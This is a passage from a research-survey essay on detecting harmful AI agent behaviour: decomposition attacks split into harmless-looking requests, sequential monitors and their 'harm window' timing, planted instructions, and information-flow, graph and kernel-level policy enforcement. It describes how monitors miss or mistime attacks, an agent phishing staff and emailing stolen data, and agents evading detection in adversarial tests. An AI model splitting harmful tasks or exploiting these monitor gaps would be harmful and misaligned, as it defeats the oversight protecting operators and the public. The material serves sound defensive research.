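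In one example from the paper, a student posts a screenshot of an email accepting a submission to a security conference, with the personal details blacked out, and says it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the site shows that it was posted from a city with only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so such an agent can look for a first author from that university. None of these sources identifies the account's owner.

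Low costs like these undermine the argument from effort. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 employees whose names are public, and an adversary wants a profile of each. At three hours per profile, a person would need 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work, which is the Manhattan Project's guideline. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, an agent would do the job for less than $30,000, and 100 copies of it could finish in about 17 hours. Secrets would no longer be safe if they depended on nobody bothering to compile the facts.

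The argument from expert judgement weakens too, because the agent in the example selects and interprets information as well as collecting it. Tallam cites an experiment by Li (2026) in which agents with web search identified people from anonymised interviews using searches that each looked harmless. A government can still keep its own evaluations secret, but it can't assume that an adversary without specialists will fail to produce similar ones.

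This strengthens Quist's case for controlling the items themselves, and Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that publishers strip hidden data from files and make records harder to link. The same point also gives officials a reason to withhold far more. In 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy told the officials who write its classification guides to consider classification by compilation because its networks and websites held so much data. That reasoning could now justify hiding almost any fact about a public employee. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) describes overclassification in general as rampant.

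A government's own staff may also compile secrets by accident. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that connect to the internet or lack accreditation. An employee who enters only unrestricted items obeys that rule, but the system might still combine them into something an official could classify under section 1.7(e).

Quist's objection has less force for a company that runs an agent. The company may forbid its agent to build profiles of private individuals because it doesn't want to do that to people, or because the law forbids it. The prohibition makes sense even if anyone else could compile the same profile for $3, because the company is trying to control its own agent's conduct. It can detect a violation in the agent's trace without knowing what outsiders could find.

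### Combinations nobody listed

Classification guides, conflict classes and policies on sources all require someone to foresee the combination. The executive order requires agencies to write classification guides and review them periodically, but the Army classified its single-unit ratings only after a reporter had asked for all of them. An operator can likewise add a combination to its list after an incident, which protects against a repeat but doesn't recover the customer list that has already gone out.

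A combination of actions can also do damage without revealing anything. Suppose an agent is allowed to switch off backups to save storage costs and to delete old files. If it does both to the same folder, the files cannot be recovered. An operator can adapt the Chinese Wall to prevent this, withdrawing the agent's permission to delete from a folder once it has switched off that folder's backup. The operator can write this rule because the two actions can be named beforehand. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a harmful program that an agent builds out of twenty ordinary functions, since the same functions could go into thousands of legitimate programs.

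## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

When nobody has listed a dangerous combination beforehand, a monitor has to infer the requests' purpose from the requests themselves. A split request, which researchers usually call a decomposition attack, is a harmful task that a user presents to an AI system as a series of parts that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state got Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, partly by giving it small tasks that seemed innocent out of context.

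A better filter for single requests can't solve this, because an honest programmer may send exactly the same request as a thief. Similarly, a better check on single purchases can't enforce a daily limit. The obvious remedy is to give the monitor more to read.

### Monitors that read the conversation so far

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their monitor is a language model that reads all of the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal. It stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold.

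For their test in *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a data set called DecomposedHarm. It covers 4,641 goals, and people checked how each task had been divided. The part about agents has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones with the same structure. Each harmful task consists of 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven.

The study compared ten models as monitors. Small models did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, when given worked examples or instructed to think step by step. Cost matters because the monitor rereads the whole conversation each time a message is added, so monitoring 30 messages means reading 465 in total instead of 30. Mixing random harmless requests into a harmful task made the task harder to recognise.

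The study counted a flag as correct if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the first request therefore counted as correct even if that request gave no sign of the harmful goal. The data also contained only the user's messages, so the study could not test whether the monitor detected what the agent did.

### The harm window

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned the agent tasks into complete runs. They had Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B model write the agent's replies, its tool calls and the results those calls returned. They also included runs with planted instructions, like the vendor's note in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. The collection has about 6,200 transcripts:

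| Kind of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Split requests, and harmless tasks of the same shape | 1,165 |
| Split requests with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Split requests that the agent eventually refuses | 1,644 |
| Planted instructions, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947 | 2,828 |

They then checked whether a monitor's first flag falls within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it announces that it will send it. It later collects passwords and logs in to the company's portal. At message 67 it announces that it will email stolen financial data to an outsider, and at message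 68 it does so. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is early, because the draft has harmed nobody yet, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

The median window is ten messages long for split requests and two for planted instructions, which the agent usually carries out as soon as it commits to them.

Pramod and colleagues tried 17 monitor set-ups. Fourteen used general language models with various instructions, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The set-ups differed in how much of the conversation the monitor read and in whether it judged the agent's latest action or the content of the whole conversation. Each monitor gave a suspicion score to every message it judged, and the highest score became the score for the transcript.

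AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well such scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

These are the results for five of the set-ups with Gemma as the monitor. "Caught" is the share of harmful runs flagged at any point, and "in window" is the share whose first flag fell within the harm window. Both are measured with false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless runs.

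| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUC | Caught | In window | Planted instructions: AUC | Caught | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; judges the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; judges the latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the conversation; judges how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |
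| Whole conversation; judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | None | None |
| User and tool messages; judges the goal, as in the 2025 study | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 0.51 | None | None |

"None" in the table means that no threshold kept false alarms within 10%. Judging content fails on planted instructions because the harmless runs contain them too, and differ only in that the agent ignores them. The monitor that judged all the tasks together gave the maximum score to 63% of those harmless runs.

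Monitors detected split requests better when they read the whole conversation and judged the tasks together. On all nine models that ran both set-ups, this gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than reading only the latest message. The result supports the 2025 finding, though the harmful requests came from the same data. Longer reasoning was less useful. With Gemma, it raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but required at least 49 times as much output, and with Qwen3.6 27B it slightly lowered the AUC.

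But every monitor was poor at locating split requests in time. The best in-window scores were 50% with Gemma and 54% with Qwen3.6, and some monitors that judged content scored 6% or less.

Mixing in unrelated requests made less difference than the 2025 study might suggest. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half, which adds three on average to a typical task of seven. With Gemma, the share of tasks caught fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, the in-window score changed by between −5 and +3 points, and the AUC moved by at most 0.012. With Qwen3.6, the in-window score changed by between −9 and +2 points. The dilution was fairly mild, since harmful requests still outnumbered harmless ones by about two to one.

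### Early flags and actions that can't be undone

A monitor that detected every harmful run only after it ended would have an AUC of 1, but it would be too late to prevent irreversible actions such as emailing out a customer list.

The poor timing scores mostly reflect flags that came too early, which makes them less alarming. Pramod and colleagues fixed the threshold beforehand using separate harmless transcripts. At that threshold, the monitor that worked from quotes raised its first flag within the window in 38% of harmful runs, before it in 52% and after it in 2%. It never flagged the remaining 8%. So in about 90% of harmful runs, its first flag came before the agent had completed the goal.

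They also examined 21 of the early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking for someone's credentials. Two were correct, because the steps were already harmful and the label had marked the harm too late. Only one was a plain mistake. Many companies would want to know that their agent was drafting a forged document, even before the agent used it.

Early flags still have a drawback. A reviewer who sees only a draft and a few searches has little evidence to act on, and may approve the run and give less attention to the next flag.

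The window ends too late. A first flag at message 67 of the example would earn full credit, although the agent had sent the deceptive emails at message 32 and broken into the portal by message 51. An operator mostly needs to know whether a flag comes before the first irreversible action, which may fall well inside the window. The benchmark doesn't measure this, but it could if someone labelled the irreversible actions in each transcript.

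The table's timing scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered Gemma's in-window scores on split requests by about 12 points on average. The monitor that judged the latest action using the whole conversation fell from 43% to 21%, below the 33% scored by the monitor that read only the latest message. Reading more history made the whole-conversation monitor better at recognising harmful runs, but also quicker to flag preparation.

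### When the agent refuses

The refusal transcripts copy a harmful run up to a certain point and then have the agent decline. An agent that declines at its first harmful step has done nothing that the benchmark counts as harm. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, always because of earlier messages.

The monitor that judged all the tasks together did worse, flagging 95% with Gemma. With most models, it gave the refusal itself an average score of 8 or 9 out of 10. It apparently counted a refusal to help with a task that looked like fraud as further evidence of fraud.

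Whether these are false alarms depends on the policy. A company that wants to find malicious users may welcome them, since someone did ask for something harmful. For a company that wants to stop harmful actions, these cases take up reviewers' time even though the agent has already handled them.

### Simulated runs and a 10% allowance

The benchmark ran no real tools. Gemma generated every search result and reply, so the transcripts may lack the errors and irrelevant material that real tools return. One model also wrote the agent's side of every run, and patterns in its writing may have made harmful runs easier to recognise. Other monitoring models produced similar results, but they all read the same transcripts.

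Gemma was also shown the harmful goal while writing, and sometimes had the agent act on it before the user asked. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 runs without showing Gemma the goal, and one monitor then caught 40 of them instead of 42. This suggests the leak had little effect on that monitor's results, though it doesn't rule out other leaks.

The start of the harm window is also a judgement. Claude Opus 5 labelled the start for the split requests, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of 40 transcripts. The median window is only ten messages long, so moving the start a few messages earlier can turn an early flag into a correct one.

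A fixed set of transcripts also contains nobody trying to evade the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite a much harder test by Najt and colleagues (2026), with 40 transcripts designed to evade detection. A monitor using Claude Opus 4.6, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, missed 20 of them in all ten attempts. In that test the agent was the adversary and could choose its actions to suit its cover story, so the result doesn't carry over directly to users who split requests.

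The 10% allowance for false alarms may be the largest practical problem, because real misuse is so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. Tightening the threshold isn't always possible. Pramod and colleagues looked at three main monitors on both kinds of attack, using Gemma, and in five of the six cases no threshold kept false alarms within 2%, because too many harmless runs had the highest score.

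### Purpose without a fixed threshold

These monitors infer purpose, as a court does in a structuring case, but they have no equivalent of the $10,000 reporting threshold, which lets a prosecutor point to the report that the defendant wanted to avoid. They have only a suspicion score, and the operator sets the cutoff based on how many false alarms reviewers can handle.

The meaning of a score also depends on the type of attack. For the Gemma monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the latest action, the threshold that kept false alarms within 10% was 8.2 out of 10 for split requests and 1.2 for planted instructions. A company that faces both has to use one threshold for both or work out which type of attack it faces before it has detected one.

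On the other hand, a monitor has the words of the request and everything the agent did, whereas a bank has amounts and dates. The monitor's reasons can also be easier to check than an official's claim about a mosaic. The monitor with the best timing in the table first picks out at least five exact quotes that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. In a separate call, the model then gives a score based only on those quotes and the first request. A human reviewer could read the same quotes and find them in the transcript.

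Query auditing also evaluates each request in light of earlier ones. Audit Expert can prove that a set of totals reveals a salary, but no one has an equation to determine whether seven pieces of ordinary help together amount to fraud.

### Requests spread over sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time misses a task spread over several. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that follows each user across sessions. It scores each request separately and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's history. A language model then reads those together and decides whether to block the user. The simulated histories contained between 10 and 400 requests.

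Keeping this record raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller safety classifier trained on similar attacks. The record's fixed size limits the computation the monitor needs, and old requests don't drop out because the user has made many new ones. But the record depends on how each request looks by itself, so it works better for tasks whose parts look slightly suspicious than for tasks whose parts look entirely innocent. False alarms also rose considerably when harmless requests made up most of a harmful user's history.

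The defence assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to that person. Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate to work without this assumption, on a stream of anonymous requests from many users in which the parts of a task may arrive in any order, with unrelated requests in between. TwinGate uses two encoders, programs that turn each request into a list of numbers so that software can measure how close two requests are. An ordinary encoder places requests with similar meanings close together. The other has been trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when they are about different things.

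For each new request, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the second encoder to compare the new request with earlier ones, and blocks the request if any of them is close enough.

In tests, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks, with false alarms on less than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the user had already received one or two answers. Waiting for two matching requests instead of one reduced the share of tasks caught from 77% to 73%, and waiting for three reduced it to 51%.

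The 0.2% applies to single requests rather than whole runs, so it isn't comparable with Pramod and colleagues' 10%. If mistakes were independent, a 0.2% rate would give someone who made 100 harmless requests an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. TwinGate might also block that person because of a stranger's earlier request.

### Unlinked accounts

Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, later found a more basic limit with Zhao and colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). In their example, three accounts belong either to one person who combines the answers or to three strangers who each need one answer for ordinary work. If the requests, their timing and the account details are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat the cases alike, however good its language model is.

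The service can then protect itself only by refusing honest users as well. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of help, and honest users send 10, 20 and 30 requests for the same pieces. The cheapest way to stop the task is to block the first piece for everyone, which costs ten honest requests. If the service is willing to block only one honest request on average, it can stop the task at most 10% of the time. For several tasks, the cheapest costs add up to a total *D*. If the service may block *B* honest requests on average, the lowest success rate it can guarantee for every task is

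1 − *B*/*D*.

This assumes that each person tries once and that the service can't tell who will combine the answers.

Sun and colleagues applied this to 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. Here *D* is 1,998, so stopping every task requires refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. A service that may refuse only 1% of them, or about 114, can stop each task no more than about 6% of the time.

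They also tested ten policies, including TwinGate and one that knew exactly which function each request would provide. Each could refuse up to 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. TwinGate's earlier success was on an easier problem, which was to tell harmful tasks from ordinary traffic rather than from honest requests for the same thing.

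A monitor can do much better if honest users keep returning through the same accounts while harmful requests come from new ones. It can then be stricter with new accounts, much as the Treasury has considered taking into account how long a bank has known its customer, but this burdens honest newcomers. The advantage disappears if people can keep trying, because each decision shows them what gets through, while the service doesn't learn whether a block was justified.

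This limit matters less for a company that runs its own agents than for one that answers requests from the public, because the company running the agents can see from its logs where the results end up. If a main agent divides a task among sub-agents, each sub-agent's trace may look harmless. Pramod and colleagues point out that the main agent's trace contains all the requests, so a monitor should read that trace.

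### The privacy cost of linking users

A public service could reduce the problem by checking identities more strictly or making new accounts expensive. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. Someone may use one account for work and another to ask about an illness. Linking the two creates a compilation, a record that reveals more than either account does, and that record could leak.

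A company can also make errors when it links accounts. If it mistakes two people for one, their unrelated requests may look like parts of a single plan. If it fails to link two accounts that belong to the same person, it misses any plan split between them. Database operators face the same choice when deciding whether to audit users separately or together.

TwinGate works without identifying users, but it stores a representation of every request it receives. This is less intrusive than keeping a file on each person, though some requests contain enough detail to identify whoever wrote them.

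Companies already judge whole accounts once they have grounds for suspicion. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarized what it had observed for each one. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators.

Following someone across companies is harder still. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, and it called for the industry to share more information about threats. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic passes intelligence from its investigations to authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. This resembles how US banks share suspicions about money laundering, and it has the same weakness, since somebody has to become suspicious first. If each of three companies has received only two harmless-looking requests,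 none of them has anything to report. To find the pattern, they would have to pool the requests of people they don't suspect, which would mean collecting everyone's conversations in one place to catch a few people.

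## Agent workflows that break limits no single step can see

A workflow can break a policy even when nobody is trying to get around it. Insurers have begun to use chains of AI agents that read applications, check the details and decide which cases a person must see. Kurady and colleagues cite AIG's report that an early system of this kind reviewed business more than five times as fast. They take most of their examples from such chains. In each example, every agent does its own job correctly and passes its own check, but the insurer still makes a decision its rules forbid.

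### Four kinds of accidental violation

| Kind of violation | What goes wrong | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold laundering | A check runs too early, and a later step takes the amount over the limit | Repeat the check on the final amount |
| Cumulative sum violation | No check covers the total | Add a check on the total |
| Authority creep | Several steps each shorten a list that determines who must review the case | Trace the list back to the original evidence |
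| Context collapse | Each summary leaves out a little, until the file supports a different decision | Return to the original file |

The three $90 purchases were a cumulative sum violation. Threshold laundering is slightly different, because the right check exists and runs. Suppose an insurer requires a manager to review any account with losses of more than $250K over the past five years. The first document shows losses of $210K, so the account passes the check and gets an automatic quote. A second document then adds a claim of $75K, which brings the total to $285K, but nobody repeats the check. The agent that applies the limit never sees the $75K claim, because a different agent reads it and doesn't know about the limit.

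Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last works for one amount, but point out that a workflow may have several, such as losses, premium and exposure, which become final at different times. A check at the end would need all of these amounts and the rules for each. Their own remedy is also a late check with access to everything, so their objection applies only to late checks with limited access.

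### Why the order of steps can mislead

In their example of authority creep, an insurer's policy sends any application with three or more significant problems to a more senior reviewer. One agent finds four: an expired certificate, an address mismatch, an unexplained past loss and a discrepancy in the floor area. Three later agents each remove one. The first decides that two addresses refer to the same property, the second matches the loss to a claim already on file, and the third finds that the floor area discrepancy is within a 5% tolerance. Only the expired certificate is left, so the software does not escalate the application.

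The count fell from four to three to two to one, and the second removal took it below the limit. Someone reading a log of this run would therefore blame the agent that matched the loss. If the three agents had done the same things in a different order, the reader would have blamed one of the others. Switching off the blamed agent wouldn't prevent the breach, since the other two removals would still reduce the count to two.

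Whether this is a violation depends on whether the removals were right. Kurady and colleagues say that deleting a true duplicate corrects an error, whereas choosing between two reasonable readings is a judgement the agent had no authority to make. If the address and the past loss were both plain errors, the application had only two real problems and didn't need escalating, so a monitor can't establish a violation by counting alone.

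Context collapse is harder still to check. An application mentions a loss of $180K that is "under investigation", along with four other facts that matter. One agent's summary keeps the $180K but drops the qualifier, and other facts disappear at each stage. The human reviewer sees only one of the five facts and approves, even though each summary was faithful to the one before it. Kurady and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which one round of compression cut such context from 25% of the facts to 9%, and longer summaries barely reduced the number of changed decisions.

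The insurance cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Three of the paper's four authors have email addresses at RunCtrl, a company in this business, and so have an interest in the problem being common. The paper describes a detector but doesn't test it.

### Recomputing from the original records

The detector saves every event in the workflow, including the original documents. Just before the insurer commits to a quote, the detector adds up the losses from those documents instead of using any total that the agents passed along. For the account above, it gets $210K + $75K = $285K, which is over $250K, so it finds that a manager should have reviewed the case.

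Some violations take more work to detect than others. Detecting threshold laundering takes one new sum and one comparison, and detecting a cumulative-sum violation takes a running total. To detect context collapse, the detector has to make the whole decision again from the original file, which Kurady and colleagues admit takes nearly as much effort as doing the work without automation.

Nobody has tested the design, so its false-alarm rate is unknown, but some errors are predictable. If both documents list the same $75K claim under different numbers, the detector counts it twice and flags an account whose real total is $210K. It may also misread a date near the edge of the five-year window. If an agent deletes problems from a list instead of marking them as removed, the detector can't count them.

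Recomputing also works poorly for judgements, such as whether a problem is significant. The detector may need its own language model to make them. If that model resembles the ones in the workflow, it may make the same mistake and so fail to detect it.

### Labels that follow the data

Recomputing works for totals, but to catch a leak the software has to track where data came from and where it went. Information-flow tracking does this with labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that puts two labels on each piece of data, one listing who may read it and the other recording whether it came from a trusted source.

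When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If finance, legal and sales may read one file, and legal, sales and support may read another, only legal and sales may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary. Before a tool call, the software can block a consequential action if untrusted data influenced the choice of action, and block a message if any recipient lacks permission to read the data in it.

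This would catch the invoice leak that Hossain and colleagues describe. The raw invoice rows would have a label that excludes the auditor, report.csv would inherit it, and the software would block the email whatever the file was called. The summary totals would inherit the same label, so the operator would still have to make an exception for them, as under a Chinese Wall.

Labels also tend to spread too far. Nobody can say exactly which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. One untrusted email could then block most of the agent's later actions. FIDES limits this by storing restricted data in a variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent needs information about the contents, a second model with no tools can read them and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An operator may decide that a yes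 or no contains too little information to carry a planted instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. With GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models, the planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against an agent with label checks. The test was favourable to the labels because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from.

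The checks were expensive even when there was no attack. These are the shares of ordinary tasks that each agent completed:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from GPT-4o confusing its variables, and a better model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the refusals were intended, and a more capable agent wouldn't change them. In several banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says, and a planted instruction also works by getting the agent to follow text it reads.

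CaMeL, a related design, goes further by fixing the agent's plan before any untrusted data can affect it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) object in *ActGov* that such plans can be too rigid when the agent has to find out during the task what to act on. ActGov lets the agent change its plan. Before each tool call, ActGov reduces the history to a fixed set of records, such as where an argument came from and whether a required approval is still missing. A language model fills in some of these records, so the facts may be wrong even though the rules applied to them are exact.

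Labels can miss information that an agent reveals through its actions. Suppose an agent books a large meeting room whenever a secret memo mentions a merger. Anyone who can see the bookings learns about the merger, even though the agent hasn't shared any text from the memo. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would effectively bar the agent from any visible action after reading a secret.

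### Dependency graphs

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a graph of events. Every message, tool call and result is a point, with arrows leading to it from earlier events that may have influenced it. When an agent tries to send an email, the software follows the arrows backwards. One rule blocks the email if the recipient is outside the company and the arrows lead back to both an untrusted document and a sensitive file.

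The graph's arrows can also run from one agent's message to another agent's action. In the financial firm that Kaptein and colleagues describe, such a graph could link the trading agent's reply to the deal data that the advisory agent read.

The original abstract reported that the system raised compliance with customer-service policies from 48% to 93%. Those figures match the pass rates on just six tasks, which the researchers chose because each was likely to provoke a particular violation. The agents passed 43 of 90 trials without enforcement and 84 with it, and none of the six remaining failures was a policy violation.

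A later version of the paper uses all 164 airline and retail tasks in the benchmark and reports much smaller gains. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. These rates rose even though the software blocks some actions. When it blocks one, it tells the agent why, and the agent can then try something the policy allows.

On AgentDojo, the checks did make the agent less useful. The graph rules, combined with a method that repeats the user's request to the agent, cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by about a quarter, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, the agent completed only 33.2%.

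The graph errs toward including extra arrows because a missing arrow can hide a violation, though an unnecessary one can block harmless work. It is better suited to catching leaks than to enforcing limits on totals. Two sub-agents can together exceed a spending limit without exchanging any data, so there may be no arrow between their payments. Palumbo and colleagues note that limits on how often something may happen currently require tracking timestamps by hand.

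### Enforcement in the operating system

Checks on tool calls also miss what a script does when it runs. If an agent writes a script that deletes a file and then asks to run it, the check covers only the request to run a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles a program's requests to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. If a program reads a file of passwords, it receives a label that any program it starts inherits. The kernel can then block outside connections from any program with that label.

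ActPlane also enforces rules about order. Many software projects require tests before a programmer commits a change (records it in the project's history). The rule has to check that the tests passed after the latest edit, because an earlier run didn't test the new code. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 popular projects give to their agents. Only 16% of the policies depended on more than one event, but 81% of the projects had at least one such policy.

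They then tested 38 rules on 114 traces that broke a rule and 76 that complied. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that work at the level of tool calls, including FIDES, detected 34% to 40%. ActPlane raised false alarms on 18 of the 76 compliant traces (24%), and FIDES on 24 of them (32%). Some compliant traces were deliberately made to look like violations, so false alarms should be less common in everyday work. In 17 of ActPlane's 18 false alarms, a language model had made the rule too broad when translating it from ordinary English.

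Detection rose to 94.7% after the model revised the rules using the violations they had missed. But the researchers reran only those violations, so this doesn't show whether the revised rules would have raised more false alarms.

In a separate test on 361 workplace and personal tasks, an agent without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It slowed the computer by 1.9% to 8.4%, which most operators would hardly notice.

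### Judging the state an action would produce

An operator can also write rules about results instead of actions. The software keeps a record of the relevant facts, such as which files are confidential and who can open each folder. When the agent proposes an action, the software works out how it would change those facts and allows it only if they would still satisfy every rule.

Suppose software enforces the rule that no confidential file may be open to the public. An agent can still move a confidential file into a private folder, and it can create a public link to a folder of brochures. But if it tries to move a confidential file into a folder and also make that folder public, the software blocks whichever action comes second. The same rule covers routes nobody thought of, such as adding the public to a group that already has access. A list of forbidden sequences would need a separate entry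 for each order and each route.

Two methods from earlier sections already work this way. Audit Expert checks what a user could calculate after receiving an answer, and Circle's wallet counts the full amount that another party could draw after an approval. Both describe the state exactly, in equations or dollars. Agents that use many kinds of tools have no such description, and there is much less evidence on how well this approach would work for them than there is for labels.

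Its main weakness is that the record may be wrong or incomplete. If another employee makes the folder public and the software doesn't record the change, the agent's next move will expose the file. The rule would also block a legitimate press release until someone changed the file's status from confidential to public. That is a minor inconvenience once a month, but people who had to do it every hour would probably stop checking what they were releasing.

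### Whose actions to add up

Any rule about a total must specify what is counted, over what period and for whom. Cash reporting rules count the cash paid in or out during one business day for the person who makes the transaction or benefits from it. The insurer's rule counts losses over five years for one account. Labels require similar choices about which data is restricted, how long the restriction lasts and whose later actions it affects.

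The owner in the insurance example is the account. The $210K and the $75K should be added together even if different agents process them for different employees. The same is true of the hospital Lotfi and colleagues describe, where several agents might each bring forward a few discharges. The total should be stored with the account or the hospital, because no single agent's trace contains all of it.

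Other limits apply to whoever is acting, and delegation then makes the owner unclear. Suppose a series of actions breaks a company-wide limit. Whether the software detects this depends on whose actions it adds up:

| Actions added up | One agent acts alone | The agent uses sub-agents | One user starts several tasks | Several users start tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's run | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
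| One task, with all delegated work | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| One user | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The whole organisation | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |

A company-wide scope suits a budget, because the money is the company's whichever agent spends it. But a data label should affect only agents that could have received the data. If one agent read a memo about a merger and its label applied to the whole company, no agent there could email a customer.

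*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's 2026 proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, attaches permissions to the task. Each task starts with a set of permissions that can only shrink, and the same set covers any work the agent delegates. When an agent asks for protected data, the software first removes the permissions the agent could use to leak it. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

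In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent starts with permission to contact the payment company's support desk but loses it before receiving the report. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent tries to obey, but the software blocks the request. A sub-agent couldn't send the request either, because it belongs to the same task and has lost the same permission.

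Each new task starts with new permissions. Protected data that enters it must keep a restriction at least as strict as before, unless someone with authority relaxes it, so the agent can't remove the restriction by starting a new task. But totals don't carry over, so an agent that runs every night would start each night at zero, and the operator would have to keep any monthly total somewhere else.

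The proposal includes no test results. Silverlock expects broad rules to deny some harmless actions and considers agents that serve several people an unsolved problem. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent in their shared channel has to remember which of its facts came from Alice's files. Limiting the agent to what both may see is safe but makes it less useful to Alice.

### Harms that no rule mentions

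All of these remedies enforce rules that somebody has written. Palumbo and colleagues say their system can't supply a condition that the policy leaves out. In the ActPlane safety test, a language model wrote the rules from a description of each task. For 58 of the 361 tasks, it found nothing specific enough for the operating system to check. Some of the 28 unsafe outcomes that got through were harmful messages, which a kernel can't distinguish from harmless ones.

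Lotfi and colleagues point out that standards for hospitals and phone networks already define acceptable sequences of actions, but that no deployed mechanism connects those standards to the tools an agent can use. Someone has to turn each standard into a check, and a language model doing this can omit or add conditions.

Silverlock suggests that operators improve their rules with experience by reviewing permissions that agents never use and denials that keep causing legitimate work to fail. Neither would reveal a harmful combination of actions that are each permitted and frequently used.

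## Violations that appear only when two agent runs are compared

The agent that reveals a merger by booking a large meeting room can have a faultless trace. The booking is a leak only because the agent would have chosen a different room if the secret memo had said something else. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain, Chen and Maple study violations like this one, which appear only when two runs are compared.

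The main example is a scheduling assistant that a user asks to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant is allowed to tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Hidden reason for a busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are true, and every step in both runs is permitted. But a colleague who has noticed the pattern can tell from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. Labels that follow copied data miss this, as they do with the room booking.

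### Rules about sets of runs

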